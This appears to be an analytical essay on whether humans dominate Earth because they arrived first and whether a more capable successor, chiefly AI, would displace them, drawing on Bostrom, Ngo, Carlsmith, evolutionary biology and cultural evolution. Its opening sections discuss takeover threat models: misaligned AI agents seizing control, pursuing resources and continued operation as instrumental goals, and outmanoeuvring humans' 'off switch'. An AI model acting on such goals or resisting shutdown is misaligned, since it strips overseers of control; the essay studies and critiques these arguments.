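# Whether humans dominate Earth because they came first, and whether a more capable successor would displace them

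## What the argument claims and what it has to prove

Humans have more influence than any other animal over which species, habitats and resources persist on Earth. Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers regard this position as an accident of timing. In their view, humans were the first species intelligent enough to start a technological civilization, and nothing better suited to doing so has appeared since. Many of them conclude that a more capable successor would take control from humans. In this debate, a successor is any later group of agents, biological or artificial, that is better than present humans at the tasks by which a group gains and holds control. Most writers on the subject have AI in mind.

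The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known wording in 2014. He wrote that humans are far from the smartest possible biological species and are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". They filled that niche "because we got there first", he wrote, not because they were the best fit for it. In biology, a niche is the resources and conditions a species lives on and the role it plays in using them. Bostrom extends the word to the role of building a civilization. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* places the sentence in his book *Superintelligence*. It also circulates as part of his *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit in September 2014.

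In the book, the sentence is part of a wider argument that human intelligence is nowhere near a ceiling. Bostrom argues that machine minds would have large advantages over brains in both hardware and software, since people can copy software, edit it and give it more memory. He suggests that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the distance between Einstein and a superintelligence, his term for a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. He then argues that such a mind would be very hard to control and could take over the world to reach its goals. Bostrom had stated the underlying view of human history some years earlier in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay for the website Edge, which credited humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to its muscles or teeth.

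### Older and newer versions

The idea that a more capable successor could displace humans is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He asked what creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that humans were building it themselves. He predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, well fed and kindly treated but no longer in charge. The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio. Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

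In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the modern version of this argument the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and gorillas' future now depends on what humans allow. Russell asks "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence, as quoted in a review for the Cato Institute.

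A year later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out what he called the second species argument in a report, *AGI safety from first principles*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the kind of broad cognitive skill that lets humans take on unfamiliar tasks. Ngo claims that AIs will eventually beat humans at the tasks that keep humans in control of the world, and that if those AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In January 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and concluded, "That's scary." He added that this is very far from airtight logic, and that he likes it as an aid to intuition.

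### The premises

Carlsmith is right about the logic. The full argument has six premises, and writing them out shows where it is weak.

1. Humans have little more than the minimum ability that a species needs to start a technological civilization.
2. Humans hold their place because they reached that minimum first, not because they fill the place better than other possible species would.
3. Ability is what gives a species control.
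4. A successor more capable than humans is possible.
5. That successor would contest the place that humans hold.
6. In the contest, the successor would win.

If all six are true, humans lose control once such a successor exists. Bostrom's sentence contains only the claims about minimum ability and arrival order. Ngo has worked hardest to supply the rest, in his report. He argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and that these AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. He expects the goals to be misaligned by default, meaning that they will differ from what the developers or users meant the AIs to have. He also argues that these misaligned agents would gain control of humanity's future, though he says this depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well people cooperate.

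Ngo also ranks his confidence in these claims, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He is surest that people will build much more intelligent AIs, then that misaligned agents would win control, then that their goals would be misaligned. He is least sure that the AIs would pursue large-scale goals at all. Ngo, who defends the argument, therefore considers it weakest on whether the successor would compete with humans. His reason is that intelligence alone did not bring humans success; they also had a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". A very capable system without such a drive might not try to displace humans. Many AI theorists reply that the drive need not be built in, because resources and continued operation are instrumental goals, meaning that they help achieve almost any other aim.

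The claim that ability gives control has drawn the most direct objections. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an AI Impacts reference page that Katja Grace wrote with two colleagues, lists three. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths, yet it is not clear that elephants have dominated moths. Calculators are better than any human at arithmetic but do not dominate anyone. Humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that generations build up and no one could invent alone.

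The elephant and the moth are evidence against a general law that more intelligent animals control less intelligent ones. They are much weaker evidence against a threshold below which extra intelligence gives a species no control over others and above which it gives a great deal. The calculator is a more useful example because it shows that "ability" needs a definition. If it means intelligence in general, the premise looks false. Ngo's wording avoids this problem by referring to the tasks by which humans maintain control, but it also makes the premise nearly uninformative, since a group that is better at gaining and holding control will tend to gain and hold it almost by definition. The argument then depends on the claim that a successor would in fact be better at those particular tasks, which include persuading, organizing, fighting and owning things as well as reasoning.

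The case for a machine takeover does not need the first two premises. A machine might surpass humans even if they were the most intelligent species biology could ever produce, and neither Russell nor Carlsmith mentions minimum ability or luck in making the case. The two premises do make a more capable successor easier to believe in, because if humans are near the bottom of the range of possible ability, there is a lot of room above them. They also remove a reason to think humans could beat a successor. A history of winning against comparable rivals would be some evidence that they could, but if humans took an empty place, they have no such history.

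### The gap between arriving first and being displaced

Humans could be hard to displace even if they came first by luck and have no record of beating competitors, because being first can itself protect the species or group already in place, which ecologists call the incumbent. A plant that has covered the ground may keep out a stronger competitor whose seeds arrive a season later, even though the competitor would have won had it arrived at the same time. When the order of arrival alone changes the outcome, ecologists call this a priority effect, and it occurs only under certain conditions. If human dominance is an example, Bostrom's remark about getting there first describes an advantage that humans still have.

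Two of the argument's premises are in some tension, because one explains the human position by arrival order and the next explains it by ability. They can fit together if a species needs a certain level of ability to start a civilization and the first species to reach that level becomes dominant. But on that reading, history supports only the weak claim that a species without enough ability cannot take control. The conclusion depends on the much stronger claim that the more able side would win even when the less able side already holds the land, the institutions and the weapons.

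A little notation helps to keep the two claims apart. Let *H* stand for human ability at the tasks that confer control, *S* for the successor's ability at the same tasks, and *P* for the protection that humans get from already being in place. The successor wins only if

*S* − *H* > *P*.

Nobody can put real numbers into this inequality, and ability surely does not lie on a single scale. Still, the inequality shows that Bostrom's sentence leaves out *P*. The sentence only gives a reason to think that *H* is low compared with what is possible. Someone who accepts it and infers displacement has either set *P* at zero or assumed that *S* is so large that *P* hardly matters. The second assumption is reasonable if the successor is as far above humans in ability as humans are above gorillas, but it needs an argument if the successor is only somewhat more capable than humans.

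In a 2015 talk, which AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", though they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this. If he is right, any protection that relies on humans noticing a danger and acting in time weakens as the successor becomes more capable. One weakness of the comparison is that chimpanzees did not design humans, supply their food or ever have a switch within reach. The publisher's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a similar concession, that "we get to make the first move", when it turns from gorillas to humans.

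Butler had noticed another kind of protection. His machines could not reproduce without people, and he wrote that if mankind disappeared, they would be as badly off as humans would be without animals, or worse. He expected this dependence to last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he thought that human interest lay in helping them do so. Humans can thus change *P*, adding to it by choosing what they build and under what limits, or using it up by making themselves unnecessary.

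### Dominance, control and displacement

Much of the disagreement about the human position comes from confusing dominance with control. Dominance means having the largest effect on which species, habitats and resources persist on Earth, whether or not anyone intends it. Control means the ability to steer outcomes towards one's own aims and to correct them when they go wrong. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, changed the conditions of life for almost everything that came after them but had no control over the outcome. Humans have both, but more dominance than control. They are warming the climate and driving species extinct, mostly without wanting to, and have only partly succeeded in stopping.

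In the argument about successors, displacement means losing control to another group. That can happen in three ways. Humans could die out. They could survive, as gorillas do, in whatever space the new controllers leave them. Or they could live in comfort without influence, the fate Butler described by comparing them to horses and dogs. He supposed that people would probably be better off under the machines than in their "present wild state", but he ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine.

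Evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for another. For example, a successor might make every important decision and have no reason to kill anyone. AI Impacts' summary also claims that once humans lose control, the future "will lose most of its value". Displacement alone does not establish this claim, which also depends on what the successor wants and what makes a future valuable, so a person could accept all six premises and still reject it.

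### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The argument's starting point, that humans dominate the Earth, holds on some measures and fails on others. It looks strongest when measured by the total weight of mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals on land and at sea have fallen by about 70 percent, to 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works. Wild species made up about 5 percent of all mammal biomass in 2020, as Nautilus reported, and domesticated animals outweigh them ten to one.

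The decline began long before 1850. Our World in Data puts the total mass of land mammals at around 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, when nearly all of them were wild, and at 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Estimates for periods this distant are rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes the media and advocacy groups for largely ignoring the uncertainty in a popular comparison, according to which people have increased the mass of large land mammals, including humans, about four and a half times. The modern shares also depend on which animals researchers count. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, puts wildlife at only 1 percent of vertebrate biomass in 2015, humans at 23 percent and domesticated animals at 76 percent, but excludes birds, amphibians, seals and sea lions.

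The human share of Earth's biomass is close to zero when the total includes microbes. Bacteria hold about 70 gigatonnes of carbon, roughly four hundred times the 0.17 gigatonnes or so in large land mammals, including humans and livestock.

Humans lead again when the measure is land use. According to *Circling the drain*, people have altered 70 percent of the land surface that plants could occupy, and the mass of land vegetation has dropped by about half since farming began some 11,000 years ago. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock production alone takes up more than a quarter of the world's land. A newer measure, biomass movement, combines how much animals weigh with how far they travel. Humans lead on this measure too, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. The estimate for wild land animals could be off by a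 factor of three, and the one for humans and their vehicles by a factor of about 1.3.

All of these measure dominance at best, as the livestock figures show. Cattle, pigs and sheep rank very high by weight and by area, but they decide nothing about their own lives. If a successor found humans useful or pleasant to keep, human biomass could keep rising after humans lost control. Population and land figures would not show that loss of control, which is the change the argument is about.

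Length of survival gives yet another ranking. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses it to argue that nobody has shown general intelligence to be good for a species in the long run. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have lasted some 450 million years with little change of form, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria have lasted between 2.7 and 3.5 billion years.

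The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Klotz compares a single species with whole groups of related species. Many horseshoe crab species must have come and gone within those 450 million years. Humans, like every living thing, have an unbroken line of ancestors going back to early life, so horseshoe crabs differ mainly in having changed so little. Klotz also warns of survivorship bias, since the simple lineages on his list are the ones that happened to last, and an unknown number of others did not.

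His second line of evidence comes from mass extinctions. When an asteroid impact wiped out about 76 percent of species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped, and mammal brains grew larger only afterwards, as mammals spread into the niches the dinosaurs had left. But no species with human-like general intelligence was alive for any of the great extinctions, so we cannot learn from them how one would have fared. Klotz accepts this, but replies that the existing record still contains no evidence in favour of intelligence.

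Klotz cites studies of living animals in which larger-brained bird species had lower death rates, but larger-brained mammal species faced a higher risk of extinction because big brains go with long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. A trait can therefore help an individual survive while making its species more likely to go extinct.

The most original part of the paper is Klotz's "existential risk paradox". He argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He suspects that any generally intelligent species would follow a similar course, and that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit the problem, because the ability to change the world exceeds the ability to foresee the results. He draws this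 pattern from a single case. The strongest objection, in Klotz's view, is that only an intelligent species could deliberately deflect an asteroid or cure a plague. He answers that humans have so far created such dangers faster than they have removed them.

If Klotz is right, human success doesn't prove that intelligence helps a species last. The argument about successors can survive this because it needs ability to win control, not to help a species last. A successor that took control from humans and ruined itself a few centuries later would still have displaced them. Klotz also grants that humans are ecologically dominant and that technological capability has decided many contests.

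## Whether humans rule because they came first

Bostrom's remark combines two claims, that humans are barely intelligent enough to start a civilization and that another species could have taken their place if humans had been slower. Neither claim implies the other, because humans could be far more intelligent than starting a civilization requires and still have been lucky to have no rivals, or they could be barely intelligent enough while no other species had any real chance of starting one.

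### The inference from timing

Nobody has measured the minimum intelligence that civilization requires. The argument that humans are close to it is based on how much faster civilization develops than intelligence evolves. Evolution usually needs hundreds of thousands of years or more to change a species' mental abilities by much, whereas people went from the first farms to spacecraft in under 12,000 years. If a line of apes slowly becomes more intelligent, and civilization becomes possible at some level of intelligence, then civilization starts almost at once by evolutionary standards, before selection has had time to make the species much more intelligent. The first species to reach that level should therefore be only just above it when its civilization begins.

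Let *r* stand for the rate at which ability rises, and *d* for the delay between reaching the minimum and starting a civilization. The surplus over the minimum when civilization starts is then about

*r* × *d*.

The inference works if this product is small, but fails if people had the necessary ability for a very long time before they used it, or if selection was raising their ability quickly in the meantime. It also assumes that intelligence was the last thing missing. If people were already intelligent enough but needed something else, such as a better climate, *d* could be almost any length.

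The delay looks long. The earliest farming dates from about 11,500 years ago, so people lived as foragers for some 96 percent of the species' 300,000 years. Cities took longer still. Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, was a trading village 6,000 years ago and became the centre of a city-state about a thousand years later. But researchers cannot tell from skulls when people's minds became like those of people today, so a defender of the inference can always argue that the last necessary change in the brain came late and left no mark on bone.

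Farming began in so many places that a late evolutionary change is an unlikely explanation. People in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East started growing wheat, barley and lentils roughly 12,000 years ago. Within the next few thousand years, people in central Mexico were growing squash, and later maize and beans, even though the sea had by then covered the land bridge between Siberia and Alaska. Archaeologists count ten or more independent origins. Humans had lived in the Fertile Crescent for at least 40,000 years before any farmed there, and it is very unlikely that ten separate populations all evolved the missing ability within the same few thousand years.

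The much simpler explanation is that all these peoples inherited the ability from common ancestors. That gives a rough lower limit for *d*. People reached New Guinea about 50,000 years ago and were farming in its highlands by about 7,000 years ago, apparently without learning it from others. If their ancestors brought the ability with them, humans were capable of farming for nearly 40,000 years before anyone did it.

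### Climate and the first farms

They were most likely waiting for a better climate. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argued that nobody could have lived by farming during the last ice age. The climate was dry and changed so sharply from one century to the next that people had no time to develop crops suited to local conditions. Carbon dioxide, which plants need for growth, stood at about 190 parts per million, compared with about 250 when the present warm period, the Holocene, began. Once the climate settled, farming became possible in many regions at about the same time. In the long run, they argue, it also became compulsory, because farmers could feed more people from the same land and neighbouring foragers had to copy them or be displaced.

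The step from farms to cities also depended on local plants and seasons. A city needs food that keeps through bad years. Dry grain keeps for years, and the Fertile Crescent's wet winters and long, dry summers suit wild grasses with large seeds. Storage improved gradually, from crude stone pits around 11,500 years ago to raised granaries and sealed jars about 3,500 years later. Animals may have contributed to their own domestication, since those bold enough to approach a camp got the scraps. None of this suggests that people had just become more intelligent.

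The climate explanation does not easily explain why no one farmed between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the climate was roughly as warm as it is now and *Homo sapiens* already existed. Perhaps people lacked something other than intelligence. One suggestion is that their diet tied them to the lakes and rivers of Africa. The growing brain needs a fatty acid called DHA, which early humans got largely from fish, and a genetic change about 80,000 years ago may have let them make enough of it from other foods to live elsewhere. That idea fits badly with the *Homo sapiens* fossils from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel, which are roughly 90,000 to 120,000 years old. Small and scattered populations are a likelier obstacle, because a band that loses its few skilled members can lose their skills too. But an increase in intelligence between the two warm periods would also explain the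 facts, and nobody can rule it out.

Defenders of the inference can add that evolution is slower than the cycle of ice ages. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago. The last ice age lasted about 100,000 years, or 1.4 percent of that time. If ability rose at a steady rate, people who could already farm when the ice age began would have gained, by its end, only about 1.4 percent of the difference between the ancestor they shared with chimpanzees and modern humans. If humans had been able to farm much earlier than that, they could have done so in an earlier warm period.

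I think this saves a loose version of the claim.

People probably started civilization with ability fairly close to the minimum needed, relative to the gap between apes and humans. They could still have ability to spare, because a margin that is tiny compared with that gap could be large compared with the differences between individual people.

There may also be no fixed minimum to be close to. Let *n* be the number of useful techniques that a population knows, *c* the rate at which its members build new techniques on old ones, *k* a constant for what they can discover from nothing, and *f* the rate at which they forget. In each generation, *n* then changes by

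*c*(*k* + *n*) − *fn*.

If *c* is larger than *f*, knowledge keeps growing, slowly at first and then explosively. If *c* is smaller than *f*, knowledge stalls at *ck*/(*f* − *c*) and civilization never starts. This toy model therefore has a threshold at *c* = *f*, but intelligence is only one of the factors that determine whether a population crosses it. A larger population raises *c* because more people try things, and writing or denser settlement lowers *f*. A less intelligent species living in large villages could start a civilization while a more intelligent one in scattered bands did not.

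### How much selection could have added

The reply about ice ages assumes that ability rose at a steady, slow rate. Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a formula known as the breeder's equation, which shows how badly that assumption could fail:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

The response, *R*, is the change in a population's average for a trait from one generation to the next. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on to their children. The selection differential, *S*, is the average among parents, weighted by their number of children, minus the average of everyone in their generation.

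A standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on most IQ tests. If the selection differential were 0.02 standard deviations, parents would outscore their generation's average by 0.3 points, which nobody would notice. With a heritability of 0.5, average IQ would rise by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 standard deviations per generation. Over 400 generations, roughly the time since farming began, it would rise by 4 standard deviations, or 60 points.

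Almost certainly nothing like that happened. The equation exaggerates change over long periods because heritability shifts as variants spread or vanish and as living conditions change. A trait that helps in one century can also hurt in another. But if people have stayed just above the minimum since the first farms, then selection for intelligence must have been weaker than even this tiny amount or kept changing direction, or the disadvantages of greater intelligence must have cancelled out the advantages.

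### Selection on cognition since farming

Ancient DNA now allows a rough check. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (*Nature*, 2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed genomes from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people.

A gene variant can become common because it helps its carriers, but also by chance or because its carriers migrate. The researchers therefore tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common each variant was, after accounting for how closely everyone in the sample was related. They found 479 places in the genome where sustained selection in one direction is more than 99 percent probable. For traits that thousands of variants each influence slightly, they used polygenic scores, which add up many variants, weighting each by how strongly it is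 linked to the trait in people alive today.

The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, with a standard error of 0.12. The scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63. Most of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero.

A rise of 0.74 is less than a fifth of the 4 in the worked example. At the same heritability, a selection differential of about 0.004 standard deviations per generation would produce it. However, the 0.74 and the 4 are in different units. The 0.74 is measured against the spread of the scores, which capture only part of the genetic influence on test results, so nobody can convert it into IQ points.

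The rise itself is also in doubt. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, welcomes the evidence for faster recent evolution, which he and his colleagues had argued for in 2007, but calls the polygenic scores the most controversial part of the study. The variants in a score often have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with nearby variants that do. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations, including past ones, so a score built from modern Britons may poorly predict the traits of a Bronze Age herder.

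Differences in surroundings can also be mistaken for differences in genes. If one group has slightly different variants and also better schools, a survey will link its variants with test results even if the variants have no effect. This mistake led geneticists to believe for about a decade that selection had rapidly changed height in Europe. Two papers in 2019 traced all or nearly all of the signal to the mistake, according to *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*. The same article describes a comparison between standard estimates of genetic effects and estimates from within families, which remove much of the influence of surroundings. The comparison attributed more than 60 percent of the standard estimate for cognitive function to confounding. Such errors can mislead research on natural selection, among other subjects, according to *Family-GWAS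 reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*.

Akbari and colleagues tested their method on height, and the enormous signal of selection in their data disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. They also repeated the schooling analysis with estimates from East Asian studies, in which Europe's population history could not have produced a false match, and still found the rise. The rise also appeared with family-based estimates, but only weakly, with P values between 0.016 and 0.029 in the three tests.

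This is a reasonable case that variants now linked with schooling became more common. It is much weaker evidence of what those variants did for people who had no schools. Many of them overlap with variants that reduce traits related to diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The researchers found no trend for brain volume, and they could not separate cognitive from non-cognitive influences on schooling. Even the present direction of selection is uncertain. In Iceland, the schooling score has been falling over the past century, whereas the family-based data suggest that variants linked with cognitive performance are associated with having slightly more children.

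The study covers only one part of the world. Hawks mentions a preprint from the same laboratory that applies the method to about 1,800 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia and finds a similar pattern of selection overall. Comparable evidence from Africa will be hard to get because DNA survives poorly in warm climates. These results also give no basis for ranking living populations, because average scores for cognitive performance are so unreliable across populations that the order changes when researchers replace the standard estimates with family-based ones.

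If the rise does reflect ability, the first farmers in the region had somewhat less ability than their descendants have now, so the minimum needed for farming is below the present average. If the rise is an error, ability may have hardly changed since farming began, and any surplus above that minimum must have built up earlier.

### What a larger brain costs

Human intelligence may have stopped rising long before farming because the drawbacks of more intelligence outweighed the benefits. *The Limits of Intelligence*, an older Scientific American article, describes these drawbacks. The brain makes up 2 percent of a person's weight but uses 20 percent of the energy the body spends at rest, and 65 percent in newborns. A baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Larger brains also need longer connections between neurons, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker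 fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40 percent.

Shrinking neurons to fit more of them in creates a different problem, because very thin fibres misfire. Neurons fire by opening channels in their membranes, and heat makes these channels open at random. In a large fibre the errors average out, but in one thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who worked on these calculations, doubts there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns.

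If these drawbacks held human intelligence steady for a long time, timing is much weaker evidence for Bostrom's claim, because a species on a plateau could be any distance above the minimum when the climate improved. If the plateau is also close to the best neurons can do, Bostrom is wrong that humans are far from the smartest possible biological species.

The evidence that human intelligence reached a plateau is stronger than the evidence that it reached a ceiling. Selection acted on the drawbacks of larger brains among foragers, who sometimes went hungry and had no surgeons to help with births. Evolution has also overcome such limits before. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, but in primates they hardly grow. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human has in a 1.4-kilogram one. Some people are far more able than average without brains that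 weigh twice as much or use twice the energy, so a species whose typical member matched them seems physically possible. A sceptic can fairly object that selection should have made the genetic variants behind such ability universal by now if they had no drawbacks, though variants with very small effects spread slowly even when they are harmless.

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), James Miles argues for a different kind of limit on intelligence. Clever primates are good at cheating one another, he says, which keeps their groups small and limits their intelligence. In his account, humans overcame this once their brains were complex enough for shared ideas, which let them live in groups of thousands. From then on culture shaped their behaviour, so natural selection could no longer make them smarter. He concludes that no species anywhere will naturally become more intelligent than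 humans.

Selection on humans did not stop when civilization became possible. If it had, as Miles argues, humans would still be near the minimum intelligence that civilization requires. Keeping dairy animals, for example, was a cultural change that gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults. Hawks argues that much of recent human selection took place in environments that people had created. Miles could reply that none of this selection was for intelligence, but he offers no evidence that culture removes the pressure on that trait in particular.

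### Whether technological intelligence was a hard step

The claim about opportunity needs different evidence because it concerns species that never developed technology. Coming first mattered if technological intelligence is fairly likely to evolve, since another species might otherwise have developed it. If it is extremely improbable, there was probably no other contender, and being first made little difference.

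In *The Anthropic Principle and Its Implications for Biological Evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter suggested a way to estimate the odds. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, which is close to half the total lifetime of the Sun. Carter saw no reason for the pace of evolution to match the lifetime of a star so closely. He proposed that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than any planet has available, so that it never appears on nearly all planets and tends to appear late on the few where it does.

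Suppose that evolution has to complete *n* hard steps in order. Each has a small, constant chance of happening per year, and an expected wait much longer than the planet's habitable lifetime, *T*. The chance of completing all the steps by time *t* is then proportional to *t* multiplied by itself *n* times. Among the lucky planets that finish before *T*, the share that has finished by time *t* is

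(*t*/*T*)ⁿ,

and the average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1). If Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all and one billion of them remain, *n* comes out at four or five. Candidates for these steps include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells and human intelligence.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady, Frank and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption of a constant chance per year. For example, animals with large brains need plenty of oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the air held too little of it, so humans could not have evolved much earlier, however easy the step was. On this view, each stage of life may have followed fairly soon after the planet became ready for it, and there may be no hard steps at all. The paper presents this as a testable alternative but does not show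 that it is true.

They also doubt that the supposed steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have stopped later ones by changing the environment or filling the niche.

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006) that some innovations may seem unique only because evidence of other examples has been lost. He compared 23 innovations that biologists thought unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly, and found that the supposedly unique ones tended to be older, as his explanation would predict. Lost evidence does little to explain why we know of no other technological species from the last few million years, because one that built cities would have left a great deal behind. An earlier one is harder to rule out.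 Schmidt and Frank pointed out in *The Silurian hypothesis* (2018) that the traces of an industrial civilization would be faint after tens of millions of years, though they doubted that there had been one before ours.

The remaining explanations are that the step is very hard, or that it is easy but the first species to take it shut out the rest. We can't tell which is right from a single success, because a planet with observers would have just one example in either case.

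Animals with complex brains lived for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed to block them, and as far as anyone can tell, none of them started a civilization. That step was therefore slow even with no humans to block it, either because it is improbable or because something in the environment was missing. Humans may well be blocking other species now, but they spread across the world so recently that a distant lineage would probably not have caught up anyway.

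### Intelligence in other lineages

Other intelligent animals help to show which steps in the evolution of human intelligence were difficult. Apes are poor evidence, since they probably inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors they share with humans. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an online essay about why the universe seems so empty of civilizations, considers two more distant relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins was a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs. The one we share with octopuses was probably less than a centimetre long, with a very simple brain. The essay argues that dolphin-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, because evolution produced octopuses from that simple creature and dolphins from a mammal that was probably less intelligent than an octopus.

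Birds strengthen the case, because New Caledonian crows make hooked tools even though their line separated from that of mammals more than 300 million years ago. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, quoted in Scientific American, finds the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. The article presents this as a sign that the design has little room left for improvement. But the similarity could equally mean that evolution has repeatedly found the same good design without finding the best one.

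The step from octopus to dolphin depends on intelligence lying on a single scale, which is doubtful. Octopuses solve problems well, but they mostly live alone and die soon after breeding, so they cannot teach their young. Dolphins are social and live for decades, but they have nothing to grip with and cannot light a fire under water. Crows can teach and make tools, but they are very small and have only a beak to work with. The rare event may have been the combination of a capable brain with hands, social groups and life on land. If so, the repeated evolution of intelligence is weak evidence of how often civilization-building species should appear.

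One reader of the essay asks whether new lineages fail to evolve into some roles because others already fill them. Any such blocking among intelligent animals has been far from complete, since apes, crows, dolphins and octopuses all exist at once. But these animals live in very different ways, and a species that spreads into almost every habitat on land could leave much less room for others.

Civilization does not look like a fluke within *Homo sapiens*, because people in Mesopotamia and Mexico built cities and invented writing independently. Whatever the difficult steps toward civilization were, most had happened by the time the ancestors of these peoples separated.

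The best candidates for a rival were other humans. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern people, used fire and made complex tools, although their line had separated from that of *Homo sapiens* at least 500,000 years ago. They show that more than one kind of human had come close to the threshold, though they are not an independent origin of intelligence, because the two lines shared an ancestor that already had a large brain. If *Homo sapiens* had died out 100,000 years ago, surviving Neanderthals might have lived into the same warm and steady climate and begun to farm. Their small, isolated groups would have made this less likely, since such groups lose skills easily. They had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, nearly 30,000 years before that climate began.

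## Whether intelligence or accumulated culture explains human dominance

Neanderthals had large brains but died out, so brain size alone probably did not decide which humans would spread across the Earth. Researchers have two main explanations for why humans succeeded. One is that individual people are unusually good at working things out. The other is that people are unusually good at learning from one another, which lets knowledge build up over generations.

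Whether intelligence or accumulated culture explains human dominance affects the premise that ability gives a species control. If human ability comes mostly from individual minds, a machine with a better mind would have what made humans dominant, but if it comes mostly from large groups that retain knowledge over generations, a clever machine on its own would lack most of it.

### Two accounts of human success

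The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore called the role that humans fill the cognitive niche, and Pinker developed the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Plants and animals protect themselves with poisons, shells, speed and stealth, and these defences change only as fast as genes do. People get around them within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect. They build traps, drive game together and remove the toxins from plants. Pinker also gives culture a role, and in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* (2013) he treats language as a way of sharing what people have discovered by reasoning.

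Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but argue that this is not enough to explain human dominance, because no one is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Their main example is the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic. To survive a winter there, a newcomer would have to invent layered caribou-skin clothing, sewn with needles finer than the thread, and a snow house warm enough to sleep in. There is no firewood, so the newcomer would also need a stone lamp that burns seal fat through a moss wick. The only materials for a bow are driftwood, horn and antler, which break easily unless the maker knows how to back them with woven sinew.

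If humans dominate mainly because they reason well, at least some of the people who use a technique should understand why it works, and intelligent newcomers should be able to adapt to an unfamiliar place fairly quickly. If humans dominate mainly because of inherited culture, people should often follow methods they cannot explain, and small groups should sometimes lose useful techniques without becoming less intelligent.

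People follow methods they cannot explain. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. The taboos reduce fish poisoning, which is especially dangerous at those times, but the women give different reasons for them. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy every step an adult takes, including plainly useless ones. Chimpanzees mostly skip the useless steps and so open the box more efficiently, but copying everything is a good way to learn a method that nobody fully understands.

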